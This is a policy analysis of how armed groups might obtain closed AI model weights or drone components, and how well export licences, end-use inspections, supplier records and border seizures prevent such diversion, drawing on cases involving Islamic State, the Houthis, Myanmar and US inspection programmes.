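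If the accusation against Moonshot is right, though, armed groups may already benefit. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so anyone can now download whatever abilities those models gained from Claude. This is the most plausible way for some of a closed model's abilities to reach an insurgent, who would only have to download a file.

### Would a state hand over a copy?

Apart from the developers and their hosts, governments are the most likely holders of closed weights. A state may steal a copy, since developers admit that they cannot stop the best state hackers. It may also pressure a company on its own soil, and RAND warned that such companies would find their weights much harder to protect. Governments can also have lawful access to closed models. Anthropic offers US agencies Claude Gov, a set of models that refuse fewer national security requests, on Amazon's classified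 cloud systems. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it was not monitoring how officials used them. Officials who use a model on a classified cloud cannot necessarily copy its weights.

Iran's deliveries to the Houthis show that a sponsor will send an ally complete missile kits. A model's weights would be easier to send, and the sponsor would keep its own copy. But while a sponsor knows roughly how many missiles its ally has, it could not limit how often the ally copied the weights or who else received them, and a copy might end up with the sponsor's enemies. If the model was stolen, the transfer could also expose the theft. To run the model, the ally would need a rack of expensive chips, which an enemy could bomb.

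A sponsor has better ways to help an ally than handing over a model file. It could run the model itself and send the ally the results, or give the ally an account on its own servers, which it could close after a quarrel. It could also supply equipment with the AI already built in. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking hacker who stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, spent several days taking it apart, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. The hacker's methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. Nothing connects this theft to an armed group, but a state that improves its drones in this way can later give an ally the finished aircraft.

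### Who would find it worth the effort?

Stealing weights makes little sense for an insurgent group without a sponsor, such as JNIM in the Sahel. It would have to defeat security designed to keep out crime syndicates, then rent or buy the computers to run the model. If the group wants privacy, open weights are far cheaper. A false or borrowed account gives it a stronger model than it could run itself, and is enough for everyday work such as translation and propaganda. Its best chance of getting closed weights would be a sympathiser who already had access to them. Finding one would take luck, and the two-person rule makes it harder for an insider to take the weights alone.

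A criminal syndicate has more skill and a clearer motive. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, nearly the size of Kimi K3's weights, so file size alone does not deter such groups. But the company was not an AI developer, and it may have had much weaker defences. For everyday crime, a stolen key is cheaper than a stolen model. Weights would be more valuable for extortion, because a developer might pay a great deal to keep them private. If it refused, the thieves could publish the weights, and every armed group could then download them.

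A state could gain a great deal from stealing a model. It has the computers to run the model and its own hackers and laboratories to use it, and it would avoid the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, has the same weights as its invitation-only model, Mythos 5, but broader filters around them, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that theft becomes more attractive as developers close other routes with tighter customer checks and defences against distillation.

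That pressure falls mainly on states and the most capable criminals. An armed group that loses its hosted account can switch to an open model the same day.

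## Do export licences and end-use checks stop diversion?

An armed group that loses its AI account can download another model the same day, so closing the account barely slows it down. Every control on goods faces the same problem. Governments usually report how many licences they refused or how many cargoes they seized, but neither figure measures whether a group had to do without. The table lists four results that would suggest a control had worked, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

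| Result | What it establishes | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A shipment stopped | Somebody caught one delivery | The buyer may order again elsewhere |
| A traced route closed | One seller, trader or crossing no longer supplies the group | Other routes may carry the same goods |
| Higher cost or delay | The group pays more or waits longer | A battle or a closed border may be the cause |
| No easy substitute | The group goes without, or uses something clearly worse | Lack of money or skill may be the cause |

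A stopped shipment is weak evidence that controls prevent diversion. One Islamic State network kept buying for about two years after an order was cancelled and Turkey sent back a parcel.

The strongest result of export controls is keeping weapons from armed groups, but this is the hardest to document because investigators can only photograph weapons that a group managed to get. Most armed groups without a state sponsor have no long-range drones, as we would expect if export controls were working. But these drones are also expensive and hard to operate, so controls may be only part of the reason.

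### How a licence decision works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. Governments use control lists to decide which items need one. Under the voluntary Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states share guidance and lists of weapons and multipurpose goods, according to UNOCT. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and large drones, and is strictest about systems that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Neither is a treaty, so each member has to write the lists into its own law. China makes most of the world's small drones and belongs to neither group.

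A camera quadcopter is far below the missile limits. A European aviation official told UNOCT that the Wassenaar Arrangement was one of the main barriers to terrorists getting high-end drone technology, but that anyone could buy an ordinary drone fairly easily and do a lot of damage with it.

Many governments also have a "catch-all" rule. It lets officials require a licence for an unlisted item if they suspect a forbidden use, such as building weapons for a country under embargo.

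A typical decision on a weapons export has six steps:

1. The exporter checks the item against the control list and applies for a licence.
2. The buyer supplies a document about the end use. A government issues an end-user certificate. A private buyer signs an end-user statement, which its own government should certify.
3. Licensing officials check that the document is genuine, for example by examining the signature and stamp, and then check that its contents are true.
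4. The officials assess the risk of diversion, using sanctions lists, records of past deliveries and public information. They approve the export, refuse it or attach conditions.
5. After delivery, the importing state may issue a certificate confirming that the goods arrived.
6. The exporting state may send inspectors to see whether the buyer still has the goods.

The last two steps are the least common. IANSA (2022), a network of groups that campaign against small-arms violence, argues that exporters should verify the arrival of every consignment. GRIP (2021), a Belgian peace research institute, found that most EU countries require end-user certificates but few check whether buyers keep the promises in them.

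The United States has recently loosened its rules on drones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses goods with both civilian and military uses, eased controls on certain civil drones in January. The State Department now reviews exports of military drones under the rules for fighter aircraft instead of those for missiles, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Most buyers of military drones are governments, so the State Department's change is unlikely to put large aircraft directly in insurgents' hands, but it could supply more of them to armies that may later lose them or pass them on.

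### What the certificates contain

A licensing official who has never met the buyer depends heavily on paperwork. *End-User Documentation*, published by Conflict Armament Research (CAR) in 2019, examined a sample of end-user documents and called export certification practices "deeply inconsistent". *Preventing Diversion Through End-Use and End-User Controls* (Domit, Stohl, Bramlett and colleagues, 2025), a joint brief by CAR, the UN's disarmament research institute and the Stimson Center, an American think tank, reports that the sample consisted of 75 documents that 15 countries had sent CAR in reply to trace requests. The documents spanned 20 years, and all of them related to transfers of weapons or ammunition that had ended in diversion.

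Only 35 of the 75 documents clearly named the exporting company, and only 14 gave its full address. Nearly half of the end-user certificates had no reference number of their own. One authority issued two documents with the same number five years apart, probably because of poor record-keeping. Some documents listed the end user only as "government", without specifying a ministry or force.

Conflict Armament Research (CAR) sampled only transfers that ended in diversion, so its sample can't show that a poor certificate makes diversion more likely. Certificates for weapons that stayed with their buyers may be just as poor. The sample does show that governments approved exports without the information they needed to check who was involved.

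In a case CAR investigated in 2016, a European state had approved an ammunition export based on a certificate from which someone had removed the name of the broker who arranged the deal. The ammunition later reached an armed group in South Kordofan, Sudan. If licensing officials had insisted on the name, they could have checked the broker against sanctions lists.

Other certificates are forgeries. UN experts on Côte d'Ivoire, which was then under an arms embargo, obtained one in 2006 for 450,000 rounds of ammunition and 200 rockets. It appeared to come from Burkina Faso and bore the same date and reference number as a genuine certificate. Burkina Faso's government confirmed that it was false. Officials can catch such forgeries by asking the government named on the certificate, and Brazil reports that it can make this check when it sees a risk.

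Of the 70 states whose first reports under the Arms Trade Treaty are public, at least 61 described using end-use documents, and 52 said they would supply them to exporting states on request. The reports are the states' own accounts, and a state can require a certificate without reading it closely.

Better paperwork would do little to stop a government from signing a genuine certificate and then breaking its promise. Domit and colleagues list this among the known ways controls fail, along with senior officials providing authentic certificates for money or strategic advantage. A certificate also cannot stop fighters from capturing weapons from the army that lawfully bought them.

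### Two orders for civilian parts

Multipurpose components often need no licence, so there may be no certificate to check. For example, *Turkish missiles used in Syria include Europe-produced parts* (Sewell, 2022) describes a Conflict Armament Research case in which a Dutch manufacturer agreed in 2018 to supply 20,000 to 25,000 electromagnetic brakes to a Turkish company. The buyer said they were for blood analysis machines in ambulances.

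Between September 2021 and June 2022, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) examined the remains of 17 Turkish missiles in north-east Syria and found brakes with markings consistent with one manufacturer's production. That manufacturer told CAR it had stopped doing business with the buyer. CAR said existing export controls did not appear to cover important commercial parts in the missiles, and it did not accuse any seller of breaking the law.

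The manufacturer closed a traced route, the second result in the table, but it did so because of field tracing, about four years after it agreed to the sale. Nobody has shown that the missile maker ran short of brakes or had trouble finding others. The user was a state under no multilateral embargo, so the case is better evidence about civilian declarations than about armed groups. A licensing official might have asked why ambulances needed so many brakes, but no licence was required, so no official had to look at the order.

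In May 2021, officials in the Philippines held an export of 117 boxes containing 900 kilograms of servomotors, which are motors that move a part to a set position and hold it there. The exporter had declared them for use in robotics. But according to APLN's *Armed Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, an article from a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, UN reports had identified servomotors from the same company in one-way attack drones in the Middle East. The model on order also had higher specifications than civilian uses required. The authorities refused the licence, the first refusal under the country's law on strategic goods.

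The case seems to have begun with a confidential tip from a foreign partner, which reached officials while the goods were still in a warehouse. Officials then had to find the shipment, recognise the part and connect it to published findings about weapons in another region. An inspector with only the declaration would have had little reason to stop the shipment. Field tracing helped here too, because licensing officials could compare the order with the UN reports.

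The refusal led to a lasting rule. In June 2023 the Strategic Trade Management Office's *Memorandum Circular No. 23-06* (2023) required exporters to get a licence for certain servomotors, even though these were not on the national control list. The office also told exporters to do their own extra checks, because they know best what their products can do.

This is good evidence that a control stopped a shipment, but much weaker evidence that anyone was left without the motors. The published accounts do not identify the final user, and the buyer may have found the same motors in another country. Other governments would have to adopt similar rules before the buyer had trouble finding a substitute.

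### What inspectors find

The United States runs two large inspection programmes. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers weapons that American companies sell abroad under licence. Officials may check the foreign parties before approving a licence, before the goods leave or after delivery. The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons that the US government supplies to other governments.

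In the 2025 fiscal year, Blue Lantern officials started more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350 cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. They judged 27 per cent of the closed cases "unfavourable", meaning they could not confirm that the deal or the parties were sound. The table compares this with earlier years, using summaries by the same firm and, for 2022, by Washington Tariff & Trade Letter.

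| Fiscal year | Unfavourable cases | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Over 40% | Damaging information about the foreign party |
| 2022 | 30% | Inconsistent details, or no reply from the foreign party |
| 2024 | More than a third | Refusal to cooperate |
| 2025 | 27% | Refusal to cooperate |

These rates do not measure diversion. Officials documented no actual or potential diversion in 2019 or 2022, but they found five unauthorised retransfers in the first year and three in the second, which are also a form of diversion. Most of the other cases involved missing answers, unreliable companies or orders that nobody could confirm.

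The rates also cannot be applied to American arms exports as a whole. Officials use a watch list of about 295,000 names to help choose which deals to check, so the sample probably contains more suspicious deals than average. The regional figures are unstable. In South and Central Asia the unfavourable rate rose from 17 per cent in 2024 to 50 per cent in 2025, but only about 4 per cent of the checks begun in 2025, or roughly 16, were in that region. A handful of uncooperative companies could explain the whole change.

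Blue Lantern's clearest benefit comes before delivery. When a check goes badly, officials can refuse the licence, remove a company from it or add the company to the watch list. These actions stop shipments, but the published summaries do not show what the rejected buyers did next.

Golden Sentry has two levels of inspection. For most equipment, American officials at an embassy must make at least one routine check every quarter, often while visiting a base for another reason. For the most sensitive weapons, they must assess storage security and check the inventory by serial number every year. One official told GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that he always examined the seals on missile containers and looked for tampering if one was broken (*U.S. Arms Transfers*, 2025).

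These visits do find losses. One inspector found night-vision devices missing during an inventory check. Another noticed markings on vehicles that suggested they had gone to an unauthorised unit. But GAO found that 15 other incidents came to light through the partner government's own reports, and 12 through news and social media.

The audit was much more critical of how possible violations were followed up. By February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking 158 possible violations of American conditions, some of which involved misuse or poor security rather than diversion. The State Department, which has to investigate them, had recorded nothing about its progress or conclusions for 76. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 had been with the State Department for more than three years.

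In one case, reported in April 2022, an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The tracker contained the missile's serial number and showed the case as closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO he had not investigated it. Another official could not remember a 2020 report that a US military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation, and that case was still open five years later.

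GAO also examined 12 incidents in detail. While those were under investigation, the United States approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the governments involved. The sample was not random, and some incidents may have been minor or unfounded. Still, officials can hardly consider a government's record before investigators have established what it did. Since 2019, the State Department had reported three violations to Congress.

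In one case the State Department followed up properly, concluded that a partner had made an unauthorised transfer, paused security assistance to it and redirected millions of dollars. The department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, including clearer rules on which incidents to report and how to investigate them.

Inspectors also need access and staff. Several embassy teams told GAO that fighting or host government restrictions kept them from inspecting weapons stores. Since 2022, partners in dangerous areas have been allowed to count their own weapons and report the results. In Ukraine, American auditors first found gaps in the tracking of sensitive weapons, then found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded monitoring, according to The Intercept (2025). That improvement was in how thoroughly officials tracked weapons, and Ukraine had strong reasons to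 cooperate.

The US Commerce Department, which licenses many firearm exports, has a conflict of interest. GAO found that the staff who introduce American gun companies to foreign distributors may later have to inspect those distributors. A bad report could cost the companies sales that the inspector had helped to arrange.

### The Swiss and German checks

Switzerland began its inspections after a Middle Eastern country broke a signed promise not to re-export Swiss hand grenades. Switzerland had exported more than 225,000 of them to that country in 2003. The following year the country donated some to another government, which later lost them. Swiss media reported the grenades in Syria in 2012, and a CAR team documented one in Aleppo province in 2021.

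In 2012 Switzerland reworded its declaration to make clear that "re-export" includes gifts and loans. It also began to require a senior official's signature and, for riskier destinations, the right to inspect the goods on site. In 2013 it became the first European country to carry out systematic inspections. Swiss officials try to see every item and compare its serial number with the delivery list.

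Germany gave itself similar powers over small arms in a 2015 reform, as GRIP describes. In April 2025 the EU's governments tightened their common rules on arms exports and agreed to explore joint checks on end users.

On-site inspection provides much better evidence than a certificate, because an inspector can check whether a particular rifle is still in the armoury. It can't reveal that a soldier lent the rifle to a militia and took it back before the visit. Its main value may be deterrence, since an importing government that wants more weapons has a reason to keep the first batch. Deterrence is hard to measure because a clean inspection may mean either that the threat of a visit worked or that the buyer would have kept its promise anyway.

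Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, doubts in *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle* that exporters always want to know whether their weapons have been diverted. Few governments can afford credible inspections, and those that find diversion might lose a lucrative contract or a useful ally. The Arms Trade Treaty encourages exporters to reconsider an approved sale when new information appears, but does not require it. Ploughshares cites American-made armoured vehicles that the UAE imported and a militia in Yemen later received. It says most suppliers to Saudi Arabia and the UAE appear to have taken no steps to prevent diversion to the war in Yemen.

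Inspections also depend on the exporter having some power over the buyer. They would probably have done little to stop the Bulgarian missile that reached Islamic State within 59 days of leaving for the United States, because Bulgaria would have had to inspect the US Army within weeks.

### China's drone controls

China's rules matter more for small drones than any Western control list, because so many drones and parts come from Chinese factories. In July 2023 China's commerce ministry announced that, from 1 September, exporters would need licences for certain drone engines, cameras, lasers, radio equipment and anti-drone systems. It also temporarily controlled exports of some consumer drones, for up to two years, and banned exports of other civil drones for military purposes.

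A year later, the ministry lifted the temporary control on consumer drones and added controls on more specialised parts, such as infrared imaging equipment. It also prohibited the export of any civil drone that the seller knows, or should know, is meant for terrorism or military use. The ban covers an armed group's purchases, but a shop assistant who sells one quadcopter for cash has no reason to know what the customer will do with it.

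Myanmar is the best test of how export controls affect armed groups, because its resistance forces rely heavily on commercial drones and parts. Press reports in 2025 described sharp price rises and shortages after China tightened exports. Higher prices are the third result in the table, and therefore better evidence than a seizure.

However, China's licensing changes may not be the only reason prices rose. After rebels captured the northern city of Lashio in 2024, China also closed border crossings and pressed armed groups along its frontier to stop fighting. The army's jamming improved too, so the rebels needed more replacement drones while supplies were falling. The controls may have made the resistance's drone campaign smaller and more expensive, but they did not end it.

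The restrictions did not weaken both sides equally, and the army regained ground with Chinese and Russian support. China can therefore restrict an armed group's supply without cutting off the government the group is fighting, which is how an export control on diversion is supposed to work. Whether a restriction reduces violence depends on what the government does with its advantage.

Judging by the seizures, the Houthis have been less affected. Inspectors found Chinese drone engines and kits in January and May 2025, 16 and 20 months after China's rules took effect. Some of the goods may have been too basic to need a licence, but licensing cannot stop drone engines declared as fabrics unless somebody opens the container.

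Governments at war have found ways to keep buying drones and parts despite export controls. Ukraine built huge numbers of drones in 2024, after China had introduced its first controls, and many of them contained Chinese parts. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had stopped selling one popular quadcopter to Ukraine while continuing to supply Russia. China denied favouring either side's military. If Zelensky was right, China's restrictions depended on politics as well as on its published rules. Armed groups have less money than Ukraine and fewer people buying for them, so the same rules may affect them more, but they also need far fewer drones.

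### Export rules for model weights

The United States briefly extended export licensing to AI models. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which covered advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and close allies.

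The rule did not cover open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the strongest open one, because there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly three to eight months on most general measures. If that gap held, the rule would have covered each new closed model for less than a year.

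Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, arguing that it would have burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries. Therefore, nobody can say from experience whether the rule would have worked.

Proposals to restrict the open release of AI models have made little progress. In May 2024 a US House committee approved the ENFORCE Act, which would have given the Commerce Department clearer power to control exports of AI systems, but the bill did not become law. That July, a Commerce Department agency reviewed open-weight models and recommended that the government monitor their risks but not restrict the weights for the time being. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged American developers to release open models.

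Insurgents could also easily switch to strong Chinese open models, so an American restriction would have little effect on what they can use unless China cooperated. A restriction could still matter for a dangerous ability that only an American model had, if it was imposed before that model's release.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists have a similar gap because they generally leave out software that is freely available to the public. That exemption protects ordinary research and trade, but it also allows free autopilot and image-recognition programs to cross borders without a licence.

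### Why inspectors cannot count copies

End-use checks work for weapons because a weapon can only be in one place, so a missing serial number points to a loss. They would not detect a copied AI model, because a customer who gave an armed group a copy would still have the original to show the inspector.

Counting the copies of an AI model on a customer's computers would not reveal diversion. The customer may have good reasons to keep several copies, and copying the model to a disk elsewhere would leave the inventory unchanged. A watermark would help only after somebody had recovered the leaked file.

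Part of the Golden Sentry method would still be useful for a closed model held in a few data centres, though it makes no sense for a model that millions of people may download. Golden Sentry's most thorough inspections assess the storage site as well as counting the weapons. Inspectors could likewise check who can access a model's weights, how much data can leave the building and whether the access records are complete. They could judge how likely a leak was, but could not prove that none had happened.

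### What the UN talks say about terrorist groups

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 its members adopted 11 guiding principles. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, protection against hacking, "the risk of acquisition by terrorist groups" and the risk of proliferation, meaning the spread of the weapons to more users.

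The principles are not binding, and this one requires a state only to consider the risk. It does not specify how to guard the weapons, whom a state may sell them to or what to do after a theft. In a December 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, the UN General Assembly also raised the possibility of proliferation to non-state groups but created no duty to prevent it.

Even so, the principle sensibly gives states the main responsibility for purpose-built weapons. An army that buys drones able to select their own targets can decide how to store them, and a government can refuse to export them to an ally that has lost weapons before. Neither measure would stop a workshop from fitting a free tracking program to a hobby drone, because no state ever had custody of the resulting weapon.

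## Do supplier checks, sales records and seizures stop diversion?

Many small drones cross borders without an export licence, so the companies that make, ship and sell them do much of the checking. Governments can step in at the border, and later through sanctions and criminal trials. Armed groups have used shop-bought drones widely for only about ten years. There is a longer record for home-made bombs, which are comparable because their makers also rely on ordinary civilian goods.

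### From the factory to the border

UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research (CAR) identified three points at which a commercial drone could be kept from an armed group: the manufacturer can assess the distributor before a sale, the sender can describe the goods accurately during shipment, and shops can keep records by serial number afterwards. The table traces this route and adds checks at the distributor's sales desk and the border.

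| Step | Possible check | Who pays | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer sells to distributor | Look into the distributor's past sales and restrict resale abroad | Manufacturer | Distributors with a record of doubtful sales |
| Goods travel | Declare drones as drones, under their own customs code | Shipper and customs service | Sudden jumps in trade |
| Distributor sells to a shop or company | Compare the order with the buyer's business, address and payment | Distributor | Large or odd orders |
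| Shop sells to customer | Record the buyer and the serial number | Shop | The first buyer of a drone that turns up later |
| Goods reach a border | Open and search the cargo | Government | Undeclared goods and recognisable parts |

A manufacturer cannot verify who ends up with every drone. UNOCT suggests that it could require distributors to promise not to let a drone leave the country of sale without its permission. This resembles the promise in an end-user certificate, but no government backs it, and the manufacturer's main sanction is to stop supplying the distributor. Such a promise would not have closed the Dubai route that supplied one of Islamic State's quadcopters, because the manufacturer had shipped those drones directly to the Dubai company and control was lost later, in that company's shop.

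Skydio, an American drone maker, told UNOCT that its staff screen customers for unrealistic urgency, unclear or conflicting personal details, and technical demands that seem excessive for the stated use. It said it also pays an outside service to vet non-profit organisations, buys search tools to check customers' backgrounds and export compliance records, and asks to meet customers in person where possible.

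These checks make sense for an expensive aircraft that a company sells to police forces and businesses. A shop could hardly afford them for a $1,000 quadcopter, and most of its customers would see no reason to be interviewed before buying one. UNOCT gives no figures for how many buyers Skydio has turned away, so its account doesn't show how well the checks work.

New customs codes for drones could let officials notice a sudden rise in imports, but only if shippers stop declaring drones as something else. The World Customs Organization also collects reports of seizures from its members, but reporting is voluntary. In April 2023 a representative told the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism that states were not sending any information about drones.

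*Red flags in trade data*, a report by Conflict Armament Research (CAR), uses trade figures to investigate bomb materials. Turkey's registered exports of metallic pigments and pastes to Syria averaged about one tonne a year between 2008 and 2014, then reached nearly 100 tonnes in 2015. An alert official could have noticed the increase. But CAR thought that Islamic State's buyers had probably bought the aluminium paste it found in Iraq from sellers inside Turkey, then moved it out of the country themselves. Goods that leave that way may never appear in export figures.

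### What a sales record is good for

Ten of the 21 governments in the UNOCT survey said they required shops to record drone sales by serial number. UNOCT did not check whether shops complied. Some countries ban the sale of commercial drones altogether.

Investigators can use a serial number to trace a product far along its supply chain. In 2014 and 2015 CAR documented ten mobile phones of one model that Islamic State had used in remote-controlled bombs. The manufacturer's records showed that eight had gone to intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates and two to distributors in Erbil, in Iraqi Kurdistan. To trace the phones further, investigators had to rely on smaller companies' records.

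Small companies often keep few sales records, or discard them. In April 2015 journalists photographed porters carrying fertiliser across the border from Turkey to a Syrian town that Islamic State held. Conflict Armament Research's *Procurement Networks Behind Islamic State Improvised Weapon Programmes* (2020), the same study that traced the group's quadcopters, describes investigators' attempts to identify the buyers. The owners of one large dealership said they had reported all their fertiliser sales to the agriculture ministry since the 1990s, but they could not identify their 2015 customers. A second company's owner had not kept sales records.

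The fertiliser's supplier had not recorded which customer received which batch, so CAR could not match the sacks to a sale. But the supplier's list of more than 2,800 transactions showed that sales in the province next to the crossing surged in April 2015. One buyer, which took 1,842 tonnes that month, accounted for almost all of the increase. CAR found no evidence that this buyer knew of any diversion. Someone reading the list at the time could have asked where the fertiliser was going, but CAR read it years later.

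A drone shop's records would rarely contain such a pattern, because a buyer for an armed group may want only one or two aircraft. The records become useful after somebody recovers the drone, but they identify only the first buyer, who may have sold it on. Having to give a name may deter some buyers, but nobody has measured how many.

Serial numbers also help identify stolen drones. DroneSec, an Australian company, runs a public register where owners can report missing drones and police or second-hand buyers can look them up. In May 2023 the register listed hundreds of drones stolen from civilian owners in at least 48 countries and territories. It is incomplete because owners have to know the serial number and take the time to report it.

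### What happened with bomb materials

Over 20 months from July 2014, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) examined more than 700 components that Islamic State had used in improvised explosive devices (IEDs), or home-made bombs. *Tracing the Supply of Components Used in Islamic State IEDs* (2016) links them to 51 companies in 20 countries. Thirteen of the companies were Turkish, and eight of those were intermediaries that had resold foreign goods. Manufacturers sold lawfully to regional distributors, which sold to smaller businesses. CAR considered these small businesses the weakest link in the supply chain.

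Some goods reached Islamic State within one to six months of a lawful sale, which left little time to notice the diversion. Many of the materials needed no licence, and an Istanbul distributor of aluminium paste told CAR it knew of no law requiring it to make customers promise not to pass the paste on. Licensed goods were diverted too. Seven Indian companies had made most of the detonators, detonating cord and safety fuse that CAR found, and they had exported all of it under government licences.

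#### Turkey's restrictions

Turkey tightened its rules in four steps, and there is some evidence about the effect of each.

| Date | Measure | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Local officials closed one border gate to high-nitrate fertiliser | An Islamic State document complains about a blocked delivery of 125 tonnes |
| July 2015 | Customs banned exports of aluminium pastes and certain other goods to Syria | None clear, because the trade figures are annual |
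| October 2015 | Sellers of high-nitrate fertiliser had to identify buyers and send sales records to officials | A large dealer said its sales of the product stopped |
| June 2016 | The government suspended domestic sales of nitrate fertiliser | Seizures from suppliers, but no proven effect on Islamic State |

The document about the April closure is unusual because it comes from the buyer's side. Syrian opposition fighters recovered it in late 2015 from the border town of Tal Abyad. Its writer blamed the closure on "American journalists" who had photographed the fertiliser. CAR could not verify how the document had been kept, but its format matched other Islamic State papers. The document is good evidence that officials stopped a shipment, but it does not show that the group ran short. Photographs from the same month suggest that smugglers were also moving chemicals across the border a few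 kilometres away.

The suspension of June 2016 was much broader. It followed two car bombings and a report on the chemicals by Conflict Armament Research (CAR), according to CAR's *Turkish fertilisers used in Islamic State IEDs in Iraq*. The government was mainly worried about Kurdish militants, whose bombs had killed more than 80 people in Turkey, according to The Irish Times' *Turkey cracks down on agricultural supplies over terror fears*. The suspension covered three kinds of fertiliser, one of which had been on sale at almost 10,000 places. Security forces were believed to have taken 65,000 tonnes from suppliers within weeks, equal to 8 to 16 per cent of Turkey's annual imports. One producer, which had opened a new plant a year earlier, accepted the ban but said it was bad for farmers. Exports remained legal.

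CAR's director, James Bevan, told The Irish Times that the suspension was likely to disrupt Islamic State's supply. CAR teams kept finding sacks of Turkish-distributed fertiliser in the group's workshops until November 2017, but the latest production date CAR gives for those sacks is September 2015, nine months before the suspension. This suggests that much of the disruption had already happened, although CAR may not have found newer sacks.

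Turkey's registered exports of ammonium nitrate to Syria also fell before the sales ban. A columnist in Worldcrunch's *Confiscated ISIS chemical weapons* cites Turkish statistics of 1,195 tonnes in 2013, 9,542 in 2014 and 2,576 in 2015, a drop of nearly three-quarters from 2014 to 2015. These figures include lawful farm supplies and leave out smuggling. Russian diplomats claimed that 2,500 tonnes had reached terrorists in Syria in 2015, which is so close to Turkey's total registered exports that they may have counted all of those exports.

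The record-keeping rule of October 2015 fits the timing better. The owners of the large dealership near the border said the new rules had ended their sales of high-nitrate fertiliser later that year. But the group also lost its border route through Tal Abyad that year, so the rule does not deserve all the credit. A group linked to Kurdish militants killed more than 40 people in bombings outside an Istanbul football stadium in December 2016, six months into the ban. The bombers may have used old stock or another explosive. The ban may still have made bombs harder to produce, but it did not end the attacks.

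#### India's detonating cord

The best evidence that suppliers can reduce diversion comes from India. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) had traced Islamic State detonators and detonating cord to lawful Indian exports to Lebanon and Turkey between 2012 and 2015. CAR's *Stopping at Source* reports that the manufacturers responded by promising tighter controls, and that Indian exports of commercial explosives to Lebanon fell significantly from 2016. In 2022 CAR examined material from three Islamic State operations against detention centres in north-east Syria and found that all the detonating cord came from the 2012–2015 shipments.

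If the group had found a new supplier, its best-equipped fighters would probably have had newer cord, but theirs was at least six years old. CAR concluded only that the group was "unable or unwilling" to get fresh supplies. Islamic State had lost its territory by 2019 and needed far less cord than before, and three operations are a small sample. CAR also does not say whether Indian exports to other countries rose as those to Lebanon fell.

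Timing also mattered in this case, because the makers acted only after the group had built up a stock that lasted for years. Lyammouri and Milnes found something similar with drones in the Sahel, where an armed group is usually preparing its next capability before it uses the current one in public. A supplier that waits for the first attack may therefore act too late.

Detonating cord is easier to control than quadcopters because few companies make it, its buyers are mostly mines, quarries and builders, and a manufacturer can ask which site needs it. In 2015, part of a large consignment disappeared on its way to a Jordanian company. The buyer had no apparent need for detonating cord and paid in cash, and its address belonged to a car repair shop with another name. A phone call might have exposed the mismatch, but few quadcopter orders would have such obvious warning signs.

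#### Mines, counterfeits and substitutes

In West Africa, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) has documented more than 13,000 commercial explosive cartridges that went missing after lawful delivery, on the road or from local stores. It traced 14 seizures in three countries to a single mining company. Only three of those seizures were linked to terrorism, and CAR thinks most of the missing explosives probably went to illegal mines. The company has since begun working with the manufacturer on better storage and handling. CAR has not published figures showing whether the company's losses fell.

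Conflict Armament Research's *Upstream IED Prevention* reports that an Istanbul distributor, which had sold six tonnes of aluminium paste to a phone shop, began recording sales by batch after the organisation contacted it. These records would help investigators identify the buyer of a particular drum, but they do not prevent a sale.

A manufacturer's checks on its customers can't stop counterfeit parts, because the manufacturer doesn't sell them. CAR asked the chip maker STMicroelectronics about parts bearing its name from bombs in Yemen and Bahrain. Some were counterfeit, including three of the seven from Yemen, which investigators had recovered from three different armed groups.

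Maiko Takeuchi, a former UN sanctions expert, told a Conflict Armament Research (CAR) event that bomb makers are skilled enough to replace any single item that authorities cut off. Mike Lewis, who then led CAR's investigations, agreed that no control list could keep up with them, but argued that good marks and records would still let investigators track parts after export. Substitution weakens a ban on one material, but bomb makers who have to use a worse one may work more slowly and produce fewer bombs. CAR also found matching handwriting on labels attached to bomb switches from different districts of north-east Syria, which suggests that a few people made many of them. Those people would be harder to replace than a material such as fertiliser.

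### Seizures on land and at sea

Eleven of the 21 governments told UNOCT that they had seized drones or drone parts in the previous ten years. Police had made seizures in all 11 states, the armed forces in nine, and customs and border services in seven. Some of these cases involved drones caught over prisons or held by local criminals, so the total does not show how many supply lines the seizures interrupted.

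A single border search can intercept a useful quantity of drone parts. A Yemeni government representative described two shipments bound for the Houthis that officers found by opening packages by hand. They found 548 propellers in April 2022 and 100 engines, each able to power a 95-kilogram aircraft, in January 2023. If the Houthis had no spare engines, the second seizure would have meant up to 100 fewer large drones. Officers need to be able to recognise drone parts, and one government has given a list of them to all its ports and border units. Seven states in the survey asked for more training or technical help.

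Known American-led interceptions of Iranian smuggling vessels averaged about two a year between 2015 and early 2024, and nobody outside the smuggling networks knows how many vessels got through. The Houthis sank two merchant ships in the Red Sea within weeks of losing the 750-tonne cargo in June 2025. They could draw on weapons already in Yemen, so the attacks do not prove that the seizure was useless.

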